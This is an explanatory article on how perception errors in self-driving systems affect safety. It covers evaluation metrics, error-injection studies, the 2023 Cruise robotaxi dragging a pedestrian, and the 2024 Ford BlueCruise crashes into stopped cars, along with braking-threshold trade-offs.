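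Philion and colleagues tested PKL on nuScenes, a public dataset of driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. They deleted five vehicles from each scene and varied which ones. PKL got worse when the missing vehicles were closer or faster, while the standard nuScenes score barely changed. They also used PKL to rank scenes processed by a leading detector. In the worst-ranked scene, the detector reported a nonexistent object directly in front of the car. In the best-ranked scene, it reported several nonexistent pedestrians, but the car was waiting at a light.

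The researchers also asked online workers which of two sets of errors was more dangerous, using 75 scenes where PKL and the nuScenes score disagreed. The workers agreed with PKL in 79% of 730 responses. This is modest support for PKL, because some comments suggested that workers misunderstood the task, and people's sense of danger may not match actual crash risk.

PKL measures how much a plan changes, not whether it gets worse. If an error makes the planner pass an obstacle on the left instead of the right, PKL may be high even though both routes are safe. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) addresses this by treating the planner as choosing the action with the highest expected utility and scoring errors by their effect on that utility. According to the paper, every planner-centred score depends on the planner, so scores from different planners aren't comparable. If a planner gives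 pedestrians too little weight, such a score could also make a missed pedestrian look harmless.

Conventional detection scores can still indicate how well an agent will drive. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 detectors in a complete driving system in the CARLA simulator. The nuScenes score, which combines average precision with errors in properties such as position and orientation, correlated with driving performance better than average precision did. The paper also advised against relying on planner-centred measures alone.

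### How many errors planners absorb

If planners ignore most errors, improving perception should often make no difference to the car's actions. Pham Cong and Ho (2026), in *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, tested this by running the same detector on low- and high-resolution images and passing both results to a simple braking controller. The controller could keep its speed, slow down or brake hard. They scored each command against what the true scene required, with penalties for braking too little, braking unnecessarily and changing commands. The value of the better images for a given frame was

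V = loss with low resolution - loss with high resolution

On nuScenes, V was nonzero in only 273 of 3,376 frames (8%). In 39.6% of those, the higher resolution made the decision worse. In one frame, the detector found a bus that it had missed at low resolution, but the system wrongly placed the bus in the car's path, and the controller braked hard. Finding the bus would still have counted in the detector's favor in an accuracy score.

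A larger test on 850 scenes, including night and rain, gave similar results. Resolution mattered on 8% of frames, and high resolution was worse on 47% of those, so using it everywhere did not reliably reduce the total loss.

How much perception error a planner can tolerate without changing its action depends on its design. On another dataset, the better images changed the safety loss of a simple car-following rule in 5 of 1,440 situations, and that of a more elaborate planner in 45. They changed the loss of a learned planner on 1,612 of 2,655 nuScenes frames. Much of this difference comes from how loss was measured. The learned planner's loss was its distance from the human driver's path, so even a tiny shift counted. In a controller with three commands, a small error changes the command only if it moves an estimate across a threshold.

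*Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that low-resolution perception led to the same action as a higher-resolution reference on 79–93% of frames, depending on the dataset. This high agreement offers limited reassurance because only 10–24% of frames required any braking. On most of the others, a system that detected nothing would also have correctly kept going, so the errors that matter are concentrated in the few frames where the car has to respond.

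Their method looks for those frames by adding a hypothetical object to the planner's input and checking whether its action would change. If the car is driving freely, an object in the stretch of road it needs for stopping would change the action, but one far to the side would not. If the car is already braking hard, another obstacle can't make this controller brake harder, so the software checks whether the object that triggered the braking is really there. The system used high resolution only where it could affect the action, and matched the reference on about 98% of frames with about a quarter of the pixels.

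### Injecting errors into a simulation

Researchers can also create errors deliberately and watch what the car does. A perception error model replaces the sensors and perception software in a simulator. It takes the true list of objects and alters it with chosen probabilities, for example by deleting or moving some objects. Testers can then change one kind of error at a time without simulating every lidar pulse.

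*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) connected models of perception error to Apollo, an open-source driving system. In one set of tests, the car followed another vehicle to a red light while intermittently failing to detect it. Detection followed a two-state Markov chain, in which the vehicle is either detected or missed and each state has a fixed chance of switching to the other at each step. This let the researchers vary the share of missed frames separately from the length of the gaps. Collisions fell as the detection rate rose to about 75%, but higher rates brought no further reduction. The length of the gaps had a much larger effect, and the car could avoid a collision even with a low detection rate if every gap was short.

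In another test, a pedestrian crossed the road away from a crosswalk. The software detected the pedestrian in every frame but sometimes failed to link the detection to earlier ones, much as Uber's software did. As the chance of losing this link approached 50%, the car could no longer estimate the pedestrian's velocity and did not brake.

Frequent short interruptions were therefore tolerable in the first test but dangerous in the second. The vehicle ahead was already in the car's path, so the car needed only an occasional position to determine that it had to slow down. The pedestrian was still outside the path, and the car could predict a collision only from an unbroken history of the pedestrian's positions. Random errors in those positions had little effect on safety, even with a standard deviation as high as 12% of the distance.

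These results are only as realistic as the error model. In *PEM*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) fitted their error model to nuScenes data to make it more realistic, then used it to compare cameras, lidar and a combination of the two. But a good statistical fit may not be enough. *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation* (2021) compared several simplified stand-ins for a detector. They seemed to fit the training data similarly well, but the planner performed differently with each.

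*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* reports the largest of these experiments, a simulation of a car crossing an intersection without traffic lights while five vehicles with right of way approached from the left. The car looked for a gap in the traffic and adjusted its speed to reach it. The researchers ran 8,695 crossings without injected errors and 9,661 with error injection switched on. About 1% of the crossings without injected errors ended in a collision. The table gives the odds of a collision relative to those runs.

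| Injected error | Odds of a collision, relative to no injected error |
|---|---|
| Missed vehicle | 5.2 times |
| Blind region | 4.9 times |
| Rotated view, as from a misaligned camera | 2.5 times |
| Phantom vehicle | 2.2 times |
| Delayed information | 1.8 times |
| Wrong distance to the intersection | 1.5 times (not statistically significant) |

The effects depended heavily on the scene. Rotating the view 25 degrees to the right raised the odds sevenfold, but rotating it left had no significant effect. Errors involving the first or second approaching vehicle raised the odds five- or sixfold, while errors involving the third cut them to a quarter. A delay of 0.29 seconds made no significant difference, but one of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds. The ranking in the table may therefore not hold at a different intersection, or with a planner that does more than look for gaps.

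Injecting errors with a probability of 1% or 5% did not significantly change the odds of a collision, but a probability of 50% multiplied them by 8.5. Permanent errors multiplied the odds by 3.9, and intermittent ones by 2.3. The 3.9 figure understates the danger of a permanent error, because the software decided once at the start of each run whether to inject it, and most runs in that group had no error. If the error-free runs ended in collisions at the normal rate, roughly a fifth of the runs with a permanent error ended in one.

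The experiment sampled new intermittent errors in each processing cycle, about every 14.5 milliseconds, so it compared very brief errors with errors that lasted the whole run. It did not test errors lasting a second or two, which could hide a vehicle at the moment the car chooses a gap.

The study's finding about distance to other vehicles is hard to trust. The average closest distance fell from 8.6 metres to 7.0 with error injection switched on, but it fell just as much at an error probability of 1%, where about half the runs had only a 1% chance of containing any error. Something besides the errors probably differed between the runs with injection on and those with it off. The collision results don't show the same problem, since the odds of a collision at 1% and 5% were not significantly different from normal.

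### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test, the software processes recorded data, and its decisions don't affect the data it receives next. Uber ran this kind of test when it replayed the Tempe crash with newer software. The software decided to brake, but the recording continued as if the car had not slowed down. In a closed-loop test, each decision affects how the simulated car moves, which changes what its sensors detect and may change how other road users behave.

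Open-loop tests are easy to run and repeatable, but they can miss errors that build up. If a planner steers slightly too far left in an open-loop test, the next recorded frame puts the car back where the human driver had it. In a closed loop, the car stays slightly to the left, so the planner has to handle a position that may be rare in its training data, and its next error may be larger. Guan and colleagues add that open-loop scores often penalise reasonable alternatives to what the human driver did.

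How well open-loop results predict closed-loop driving depends heavily on the open-loop score used. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results for the same driving systems on both kinds of test. Among seven systems, the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path had no significant correlation with the closed-loop score (rank correlation of -0.36). The system with the smallest distance had the second-worst closed-loop score. A newer open-loop score, which combines collisions, staying on the road, time to collision, comfort and progress, correlated much more strongly with the closed-loop score (rank correlation of 0.90 among eight systems).

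Eight systems are too few for a firm conclusion, and the closed-loop score penalises slow driving as well as unsafe driving, so a low score can mean that a car is cautious. SafeDrive had the best results for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, but it ranked third on the open-loop score and only fifth on the closed-loop score.

Effects on single decisions may not predict what happens over several seconds. Pham Cong and Ho found 70 cases where better perception changed a planner's safety loss over eight seconds of simulated driving. The change went in the same direction as the single-decision result in only 57% of those cases, which is not clearly better than chance.

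Pham Cong and colleagues ran a closed-loop test in CARLA, with 465 runs for each version of the perception software. Preventable collisions occurred in 1.5% of runs with low-resolution perception, 1.1% with the high-resolution reference and 0.4% with their selective method. That is about seven, five and two runs, so the differences could easily be due to chance. Unnecessary hard braking was much more common, at 4.3, 4.0 and 3.1 times per run. Most perception errors in individual frames didn't change the planner's output, but enough did to cause this braking.

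A planner can also do well in closed-loop tests while barely using perception. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that most recorded driving is uneventful and straight, so a model can score well from its own car's motion while largely ignoring other vehicles. Almost any error about those vehicles would appear harmless until the planner had to avoid a vehicle.

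## How did a misread collision lead a robotaxi to drag a pedestrian?

In Tempe, the software misjudged what another road user was and where she was going. A perception system can also misjudge an event that involves the vehicle itself, as happened in San Francisco on the night of 2 October 2023 with a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. A human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the Cruise car's lane. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped with her underneath. It then drove forward about 20 feet, trying to get out of traffic, and dragged her along the road.

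Cruise hired an engineering consultancy, Exponent, to find the technical cause. Cruise (2024) published the analysis, with many passages blacked out, as an appendix to a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2024) notes that Exponent is known for working with defendants. Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, merged the two reports' timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* and judged the car much more harshly than they did. He advises readers to assume that both reports show Cruise in the best possible light.

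### Before the car hit her

The two cars had been waiting side by side at a red light, with the Cruise car on the right. Its lidar detected the woman 38.3 seconds before the car hit her, and the software correctly classified her as a pedestrian. After the light turned green, she entered the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane in 2.6 seconds and stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way.

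The table gives times relative to the moment the Cruise car touched her.

| Seconds | Cruise car's speed (mph) | What happened | What the software did |
|---|---|---|---|
| -2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph | Tracked her, but did not expect her to enter its lane |
| -2.0 | About 17.6 | The Nissan was carrying her | Began to lose track of her intermittently |
| -0.78 | 18.4 | She landed in the car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | Did not brake |
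| -0.25 | 19.1 | She lay in front of the car | Braked and steered right because something occupied the space ahead |
| 0 | 18.6 | The front bumper hit her | Registered a side impact |
| 0.23 | – | The left front wheel ran over her | Anti-lock brakes activated |
| 1.78 | 0 | The car stopped | – |
| 1.83 | Rising to 7.7 | The car began dragging her | Started to pull over |
| 5.8 | – | The dragging continued | Detected a wheel problem and began to stop |
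| 8.8 | 0 | The car stopped for good | – |

The software made its first mistake before it lost track of the pedestrian. By 4.8 seconds before impact, its predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. But Exponent found that the planner checked those paths only against the robotaxi's route and did not account for what might happen if the Nissan hit her. The predicted paths therefore did not trigger the robotaxi to slow down.

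Exponent concluded that the car might not have been able to avoid her even if it had reacted to the first collision, but this is hard to reconcile with its own stopping calculation. Allowing for brake delay, Exponent found that the car could have stopped short of her if the software had requested braking 0.78 seconds before impact. She landed in the lane at that moment, so the software would have had to react instantly. Reacting to the Nissan's collision would have given it 2.9 seconds. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 23 metres from the point of impact when the Nissan hit her. Even after a one-second delay, gentle braking of 2 metres per second squared would have stopped it in the remaining distance. The redacted passages may contain an assumption that explains the discrepancy.

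By the same arithmetic, a human driver who braked hard within about 2.4 seconds of the first collision would also have stopped in time. Exponent judged that a reasonable driver would probably have hit her, yet it gives 2 to 3 seconds as a typical reaction time for an unexpected hazard at night. Since 2.4 seconds falls within that range, it seems that only some drivers would have hit her.

Koopman also objects to the car's earlier acceleration. While the woman was crossing its lane, the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its learned model predicted that she would be clear by the time it arrived. The prediction was correct, but California law requires a driver approaching someone in a crosswalk to slow down or do whatever else is necessary for that person's safety. A slower car would also have been further back when she landed, with more room to stop.

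### How a frontal impact became a side impact

Cruise's collision detection system chose what the car should do after hitting something, based partly on what the car had hit and which side had taken the impact.

For the first question, the system sorted objects into only two groups. One was for motor vehicles and other large objects, and the other was for vulnerable road users and other small objects. It put anything unclassified in the second group. So although the software kept losing its classification of the woman as a pedestrian, Exponent found that this did not affect what the car did after hitting her. Uber's software, which ignored most unknown objects, had a less cautious default.

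The error came in locating the impact. To do this, the system checked where the tracker had placed nearby objects just beforehand. By then the woman was on the ground, so close to the front of the car that its body hid most of her from the lidar sensors. Only one raised leg, bent out towards the Nissan's lane, was still in view. The software had too few consistent detections to track her properly and placed her beside the car instead of in front of it, so the system classified the collision as a side impact.

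Because the car had classified the collision as a side impact, it pulled over to the edge of the road, a maneuver Cruise called an "outermost lane stop". It would have made an emergency stop if it had detected a frontal impact with a person. Pulling over is presumably sensible after a real glancing blow, because someone who has bumped against a door is less likely to be under the wheels.

Cruise had thus chosen a safe default for uncertainty about what the car had hit, but apparently had not chosen one for uncertainty about where on the car the impact occurred. If the system had treated every badly tracked impact as frontal, the car would have stayed where it was.

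### What the car got wrong about itself

The car was already in the outermost lane, with only a bike lane behind flexible posts to its right, so even an outermost lane stop should not have moved it. But Cruise's map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software determined that the car had not yet reached an acceptable place to stop. The car set off again a twentieth of a second after stopping.

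Exponent calls the side-impact error the root cause and the map error a contributing factor. As far as the published logic shows, correcting either error would have kept the car still, although Cruise redacted the detailed criteria for a pullover. The ranking makes more sense as a judgment about future crashes than as an account of this one, because the collision system could make the same error on any street, while the map error mattered only where the map was wrong.

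The car also failed to recognise that the pedestrian was underneath it. A wide-angle camera on its left side showed her feet and lower legs the whole time, but the software only briefly detected the legs and never classified or tracked them. There was mechanical evidence too, as the anti-lock brakes activated when the front wheel ran over her, and traction control activated 3.8 seconds after impact because her body was resisting the car's motion.

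The car stopped dragging the pedestrian because its left rear wheel was rotating differently from the other three. The software, which still had not recognised that she was there, treated the difference as a malfunction and put the car into a "degraded state", Cruise's term for a car's condition when a fault has reduced what it can safely do. Otherwise the car could have continued for up to 100 feet in search of a place to stop.

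This last stop took three seconds, though Exponent describes it as immediate. Braking at 7 metres per second squared would stop the car in half a second from 7.7 mph, the highest speed it reached while dragging her. Koopman points out that Cruise's cars had several degraded states, and that the timing fits one in which the car slows gradually.

### What the car could have inferred

Exponent and Koopman largely agree about the second movement. Exponent accepts that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on. But it explains the movement only in terms of the software's own logic, in which the wrong track led to the wrong impact location and then to the wrong response. Koopman asks why so much depended on the track. The software had tracked a pedestrian until another car hit her a few feet away. When it lost her, it behaved as if she were no longer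 in the area.

The software last classified the pedestrian correctly 0.3 seconds before the car hit her, or three frames at ten frames a second. Keeping her in memory for another second would have covered the impact. The software still couldn't have worked out where she was, because her earlier walking speed doesn't predict her path as she tumbled off the car roof. But it didn't need her position to decide whether the car should move. It was enough that a person had just been within a few feet, that the car had then hit something, and that the software could no longer locate her.

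After regulators asked whether the car should have anticipated the crash, Cruise employees described such questions as unrealistic and, in one case, as an "insane hypothetical". Their objection has some merit against expecting the car to predict exactly where the Nissan would throw the pedestrian, but it is a poor defence of the car losing track of her afterwards.

Koopman proposes that after a collision, a car should not move until it has located every vulnerable road user nearby, including anyone who might be under the car. Collisions are rare enough that this rule would cause little disruption, though it would be unworkable in ordinary driving, where pedestrians constantly disappear behind vans and into doorways. Koopman also argues that the car should have waited briefly for Cruise's remote assistance staff, who connected within about five seconds, when the car was already pulling over.

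### Why the safest fallback depends on perception

Cruise designed the pullover to bring the car to a minimal risk condition, SAE International's term for the stable, stopped state that an automated vehicle should reach when it can't safely continue its trip. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) lists typical ways to reach it, such as slowing down, pulling over to the curb, stopping and switching on the hazard lights. The name is misleading because the standard calls for a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, but the remaining risk need not be the lowest possible, as Koopman notes.

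No single manoeuvre is safest everywhere. *Automated vehicles* (2026) explains that the hard shoulder is usually the least risky place to stop on a highway, while stopping in a lane is less dangerous in some other settings. It adds that a vehicle that has already stopped can increase the risk by trying to reach a better position. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that a manoeuvre should be called "minimal risk" only if the vehicle has taken its surroundings into account, since any manoeuvre may happen to end somewhere safe.

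A simple comparison shows how much depends on perception. Let p be the chance that someone is under the car or against it, and q the chance that staying in the lane leads to another collision before help arrives. If H_move and H_stay are the harms in those two cases, pulling over is safer only when

p*H_move < q*H_stay

Suppose, for illustration, that the two harms are equal and q is 1 in 1,000. Pulling over is then the wrong choice whenever the chance that a person is trapped exceeds 1 in 1,000. That chance must be far higher when a car has just hit what it assumes is a vulnerable road user and has lost track of a pedestrian in the same place. Because the software misjudged where the impact occurred, the part that chose the response did not account for this danger.

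The Cruise car had already stopped, and the woman would have been safer if it had stayed where it was. In Tempe, by contrast, the car did too little when it needed to act. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have favoured quick pullovers because its stranded robotaxis had repeatedly blocked traffic and drawn heavy public criticism.

A Waymo robotaxi behaved differently after hitting a student in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, the car stopped in its lane almost immediately. A remote assistance agent called 911 and only later gave the car directions to move to the curb. This case was easier because the student had got up and walked to the side of the road, but the car did stay still while people found out what had happened.

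### What the recall changed

In November 2023, Cruise recalled the collision detection software in all 950 of its driverless systems. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) says that the software could make a car pull over when it should stay still, which could happen after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path. Cruise stated that with its update, the car would have stayed still on 2 October.

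The report doesn't explain how the update achieves this. The new software might locate impacts more accurately or keep the car still when the location is uncertain. The second approach would protect people in more situations, since it doesn't require sensor coverage under the bumper. The report also doesn't mention the map error or the planner's failure to account for a collision in the next lane, so a car with the update might still have hit the woman at 18.6 mph.

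The day after the crash, Cruise's chief executive called the event an "edge case" and decided against grounding the fleet. Cruise later estimated that the old software could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet driving 100 million miles in a year would have one to ten such collisions.

Cruise installed the update on its supervised test cars and promised to add it to its driverless cars before resuming service. It had paused driverless operations on 26 October, two days after California suspended its permits, partly because Cruise had not fully disclosed the dragging. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) closed the federal investigation in January 2025, citing the recall and the end of Cruise's operations. The agency had reviewed data on 1,113 conflicts with pedestrians, including five collisions, in all of which the car had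 tried to avoid the person. By then Cruise had no automated driving systems on public roads, and the main public evidence that the remedy worked was Cruise's own statement about a single crash.

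## Why are systems built to hold back braking?

Uber withheld braking for a second because it worried about false alarms, and companies that sell driver assistance to the public share that worry. Phantom braking, in which a car brakes hard for a hazard that isn't there, can cause a rear-end collision, and a driver who has experienced it a few times may switch the system off. Manufacturers therefore make their cars wait for strong evidence before braking. In early 2024, two Fords steering themselves along highways at more than 70 mph drove into stopped cars without braking, and three people died.

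### When braking is worth the risk

Suppose the software puts the probability of a real hazard at p. An unnecessary stop costs C_false, and a failure to brake for a real hazard costs C_miss. The expected cost is (1 - p) times C_false if the car brakes and p times C_miss if it doesn't, so the car should brake when p exceeds the threshold

p* = C_false/(C_false + C_miss)

Real hazards are so rare that even a very good detector produces mostly false alarms. This is a problem for a car that brakes at the slightest suspicion, as a low threshold seems to favour. The threshold is about 0.1% if a crash is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary stop. Suppose the software makes 10 decisions a second, or 36,000 an hour. If it wrongly finds a hazard in one safe decision out of 100,000, it will brake unnecessarily about 0.36 times an hour, or 360 times in 1,000 hours. If a real emergency comes up once in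 those 1,000 hours and the software always catches it, the car brakes 360 times for nothing and once with good reason, so the probability that any one alarm is real is a little under 0.3%.

By the formula, this car should still brake, since 0.3% is above the 0.1% threshold. But in a Level 2 car, the driver is supposed to brake when the system doesn't. If drivers do so in 99 emergencies out of 100, a miss by the software does a hundredth as much harm on average, and the threshold rises to one in 11, or about 9%. The car should then ignore the same alarm, and the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 3.6 million before the alarms were worth acting on. If drivers catch only half of the emergencies, the threshold drops to 0.2%, and the car should brake.

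These figures are invented, and a manufacturer may never write down its own. But the calculation suggests why a designer who counts on an attentive driver will hold back braking, and why that choice goes wrong if the driver has stopped watching the road.

### What waiting costs

The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to check more frames before braking. If nine out of ten remaining false detections disappear with each new frame, waiting for two more frames cuts the false-alarm rate from one in 100,000 to one in 10 million.

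At 74.7 mph, the speed of one of the Fords, each extra 0.1 seconds of confirmation uses up 3.3 metres of road. That sounds small, but a braking car loses most of its speed in the last part of the stopping distance. Suppose that braking at deceleration a from speed v would have stopped the car just short of an obstacle. If it starts braking later by a time t, it hits the obstacle at

v_impact = sqrt(2*a*v*t)

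If a vehicle travelling at 74.7 mph brakes hard, at 1 g (9.8 metres per second squared), a delay of 0.1 seconds turns a near miss into a collision at 18 mph. A delay of half a second turns it into a collision at 40 mph.

Waiting also does little about errors that persist. Software that mistakes an overpass for a stopped car in one frame will probably do so again in the next. A second kind of sensor can help. If radar and camera each raise a false alarm in one decision out of 1,000, and their errors are independent, both will do so in only one decision out of a million. But a system that requires them to agree misses any hazard that either one misses. If each detects 90% of real hazards, they jointly confirm only 81%.

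### What the two Fords detected

Both cars were 2022 Mustang Mach-Es with a forward camera and five radars, and both drivers were using the hands-free mode of BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system. On 24 February 2024, one was travelling at 74.7 mph when it hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas. On 3 March, the other was travelling at 72.4 mph in a 45 mph work zone on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia when it hit a Hyundai Elantra. The Elantra's driver had stopped in the left lane to help someone with a disabled Toyota Prius. Both crashes happened at night, and the NTSB found no sign that either the cars or their drivers braked or steered before impact.

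BlueCruise controls speed with adaptive cruise control, which slows the car for traffic ahead. Ford designed this function not to slow for stationary vehicles above 65 mph. A vehicle counts as stationary only if the sensors have never registered it moving, so the rule doesn't cover a car that brakes to a stop in view. At the speeds of these two crashes, cruise control would not have slowed for a vehicle classed as stationary, even if the sensors detected it clearly.

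That left automatic emergency braking (AEB), which could respond to vehicles at any speed above 3 mph. Software fused the radar and camera data and rated its confidence in a detection from 0 to 5, and AEB required a 5.

The Philadelphia car saved the last two seconds of this software's output, condensed here.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Vehicle reported ahead | Confidence | Collision warning |
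|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 71.1 | Moving, 71 m ahead and 4.65 m to the right | 0 | None |
| 1.8 | 71.0 | Moving, 71 m ahead and 5.05 m to the right | 0 | None |
| 1.6 to 0.6 | 70.7 to 71.5 | None | 0 | None |
| 0.4 | 71.7 | Stationary, 15 m ahead | 0 | None |
| 0.2 | 72.0 | Stationary, 8 m ahead | 0 | None |
| 0 | 72.3 | Stationary, at the point of contact | 0 | Requested |

The moving vehicle was probably a Hyundai Genesis that had just swerved out of the left lane to avoid the stopped cars. Two seconds before impact, the Elantra was about 64 metres ahead of the Ford, slightly closer than the Genesis, but the software had not yet detected it. From 1.6 to 0.6 seconds before impact, the software reported no vehicle ahead while the gap to the Elantra shrank from about 51 metres to 19.

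The car also gained about 1.6 mph in the last 1.2 seconds, with nobody pressing the accelerator. Cruise control may have been returning to its set speed after the Genesis left the lane, although the slope of the road could also explain such a small change.

The camera's software never detected a threat, although it reported no blockage. An image saved one second before impact shows the Elantra about 100 feet (30 metres) away, with what looks like a person standing beside it. The NTSB concluded that the detection at 0.4 seconds most likely came from radar alone, which may not have been enough for the system to request emergency braking. Antonante and colleagues described a similar failure of sensor fusion.

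Lowering the confidence requirement would have made little difference by then. If the car could brake at 1 g after a 0.2-second delay, it needed about 190 feet (58 metres) to stop from 71 mph, so it had to start braking about 1.8 seconds before impact. Full braking from the first report of the Elantra would have reduced the impact speed only to about 66 mph. The late detection therefore mattered more than the rule that blocked braking afterwards. The software may have received earlier radar readings of the Elantra and discarded them as clutter, in which case filtering meant to prevent false alarms delayed the detection. The published data don't include the raw radar readings that could show whether this happened.

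The Genesis may have hidden the Elantra from the Ford's sensors for part of the approach. With no traffic in the way, the view along the road extended at least 524 feet, or about 5 seconds of travel at 71 mph. Because the recording covers only 2 seconds, the NTSB couldn't determine when the Genesis changed lanes or how suddenly it revealed the stopped cars.

In San Antonio, the system had much more time. The straight, lit road gave a clear view of the Honda for 1,300 feet, about 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. At least some of the Honda's hazard, tail or brake lights were probably on. A Chevrolet had changed lanes to avoid the Honda 5 to 15 seconds before the crash, by its driver's estimate. The NTSB concluded that the Ford was not directly behind the Chevrolet and that the Honda had not suddenly come into view.

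Data from the San Antonio car show that AEB was switched on and that the system never requested braking. The module that should have recorded the car's detections saved nothing about the crash, so we can't tell whether the sensors missed the Honda or detected it with too little confidence.

### Ford's reasons

Ford told the NTSB that its software can mistake signs, overpasses and bridge abutments for stationary vehicles, and that unnecessary sudden braking affects surrounding traffic. It also said that the software is more likely to pick out the wrong object at long range, and that a fast car has to detect objects from further away.

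Radar makes this problem worse. It measures speed well but gives only a rough idea of shape. From a car doing 75 mph, a stopped car, a road sign and a bridge all appear to approach at 75 mph, so speed doesn't distinguish them. A car moving at 50 mph is easier to pick out because its speed differs from that of the stationary objects around it.

Distance also makes braking decisions harder. Cruise control is supposed to brake gently. At an illustrative deceleration of 3 metres per second squared, a car needs 141 metres to stop from 65 mph and 186 metres from 74.7 mph. The fusion data from the Philadelphia car included only vehicles within 150 metres. To stop gently from much above 65 mph, cruise control would have to act on objects beyond that range, where mistakes are most likely.

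Earlier crashes involved obstacles that pose the same problem for radar. In 2016, a Tesla using its Autopilot system hit a truck crossing the highway in Williston, Florida. In 2018, another Tesla on Autopilot hit a barrier at the end of a concrete median in Mountain View, California. Neither car braked automatically. A crossing truck has almost no speed along the road and a barrier has none, so a forward-facing radar can confuse either with harmless roadside objects. The NTSB describes Williston as the first fatal crash involving partial automation, so the difficulty was well known by the time Ford built these cars.

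Phantom braking is a real problem, but complaints don't show how much harm it does. Land Line's *NHTSA unveils automatic emergency braking proposal for light vehicles* reported that NHTSA was investigating 18 complaints about Freightliner Cascadia trucks braking with no obstacle in the road. The investigation covered about 250,000 trucks, so there was about one complaint for every 14,000. Many drivers never complain, so phantom braking was probably more common than that, but a complaint doesn't mean a crash occurred.

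Drivers' reactions to false alarms also support Ford's position. Drivers can switch automatic emergency braking off until they next start the car, and those who do so after a few false alarms lose its protection in a real emergency. A system that brakes less often could therefore prevent more crashes if more people leave it on.

These arguments justify demanding strong evidence before hard braking, but they defend the 65 mph rule less convincingly. The rule in effect sets the threshold for cruise control at 100%, because no amount of evidence that a stationary vehicle is ahead will make the car slow down. Ford could have allowed a milder response, such as easing off the accelerator. Suppose easing off does a hundredth as much harm as hard braking when the alarm is false, and prevents a tenth as much harm when the alarm is real. In the earlier example with attentive drivers, the threshold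 would then fall from 9% to about 1%. Slowing early would also give the sensors more time to identify the object.

The rule also meant that only AEB could brake for a stationary vehicle above 65 mph. Yet a driver could switch AEB off and keep using BlueCruise, which allowed hands-free driving at up to 80 mph. Although the owner's manual warned that cruise control was not a collision avoidance system, it didn't mention the 65 mph rule. It also said that AEB could detect vehicles up to the car's maximum speed. But Ford's representatives told investigators that at high speed and at night, they would not expect current radar and camera systems to be confident enough to brake for a stationary vehicle.

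### The NTSB's response

The NTSB largely accepted Ford's account of what the technology could do. It found that both crashes were probably beyond the capabilities of the cars' warning and braking systems. For the San Antonio crash, it named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and the system's failure to detect and respond to the Honda as a contributing factor.

The tests in use when Ford built the cars did not show whether they would brake for a stopped vehicle at 70 mph. For a stopped vehicle ahead, NHTSA tested AEB at up to 25 mph and the collision warning at up to 45 mph. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) also tested at up to 25 mph, and Euro NCAP at up to about 50 mph. The Mach-E did well in all three programmes, but only at these lower speeds. The NTSB did not test the car at 70 mph either, so its conclusion about the system's limits is based mainly on Ford's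 statements and the lack of tests at higher speeds.

In its six new recommendations, the NTSB asked Ford to keep AEB on whenever BlueCruise is in use and to do more to prevent speeding. It also asked the US Department of Transportation for guidelines on partial automation, including maximum speeds based on what the whole system can handle. The six recommendations do not include dropping Ford's 65 mph rule or braking on weaker evidence.

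Reducing speed is a sensible way to ease the trade-off because it gives the software more time to rule out a false alarm. Under the same braking assumptions, a car needs about 81 feet (25 metres) to stop from 45 mph, less than half the distance from 71 mph. Even if the Philadelphia car had first detected the Elantra at 15 metres, full braking from 45 mph would have reduced the impact speed to about 31 mph. The detection would still have had to be confident enough to trigger braking, but the car had performed well in tests at around 45 mph. The NTSB concluded that at that speed its systems would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or make the crash less severe.

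Ford already offered a version of cruise control that followed speed limits, but BlueCruise didn't require it. Drivers could set that version to exceed the limit by up to 20 mph, which would have allowed 65 mph in the Philadelphia work zone. The NTSB also recommended that Ford choose speed tolerances that limit excessive speeding and suit the system's capabilities, the traffic and the road.

### The federal braking standard

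In May 2024, NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127, which requires AEB on new light vehicles and sets minimum performance for it. A 2021 infrastructure law required such a rule. According to the NTSB's summary, a car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead, even a stationary one, at speeds up to 62 mph, and pedestrians at speeds up to about 45 mph. The requirements apply at night with low-beam headlights, which would make them much harder to meet than the older tests.

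Between 62 and 90 mph, the standard requires only that AEB activate. It sets no minimum speed reduction, so a car that began braking an instant before impact could comply. Both Fords were travelling in this range.

A car that met the 62 mph requirement might also make crashes at higher speeds much less severe. The NTSB calculated that to stop from 62 mph, a car must start braking at least 146 feet (45 metres) from the obstacle. If the San Antonio car had started braking at that distance, it would have hit the Honda at about 39 mph instead of 74. According to crash research the agency cites, the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision is about 76% at 74 mph and under 1% at 39 mph.

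This estimate assumes that the software would require the same evidence to brake at both speeds. A manufacturer worried about phantom braking could comply with the standard and still require more evidence before braking above 62 mph, much as Ford did with cruise control above 65 mph. The NTSB itself calls the benefit at these speeds speculative.

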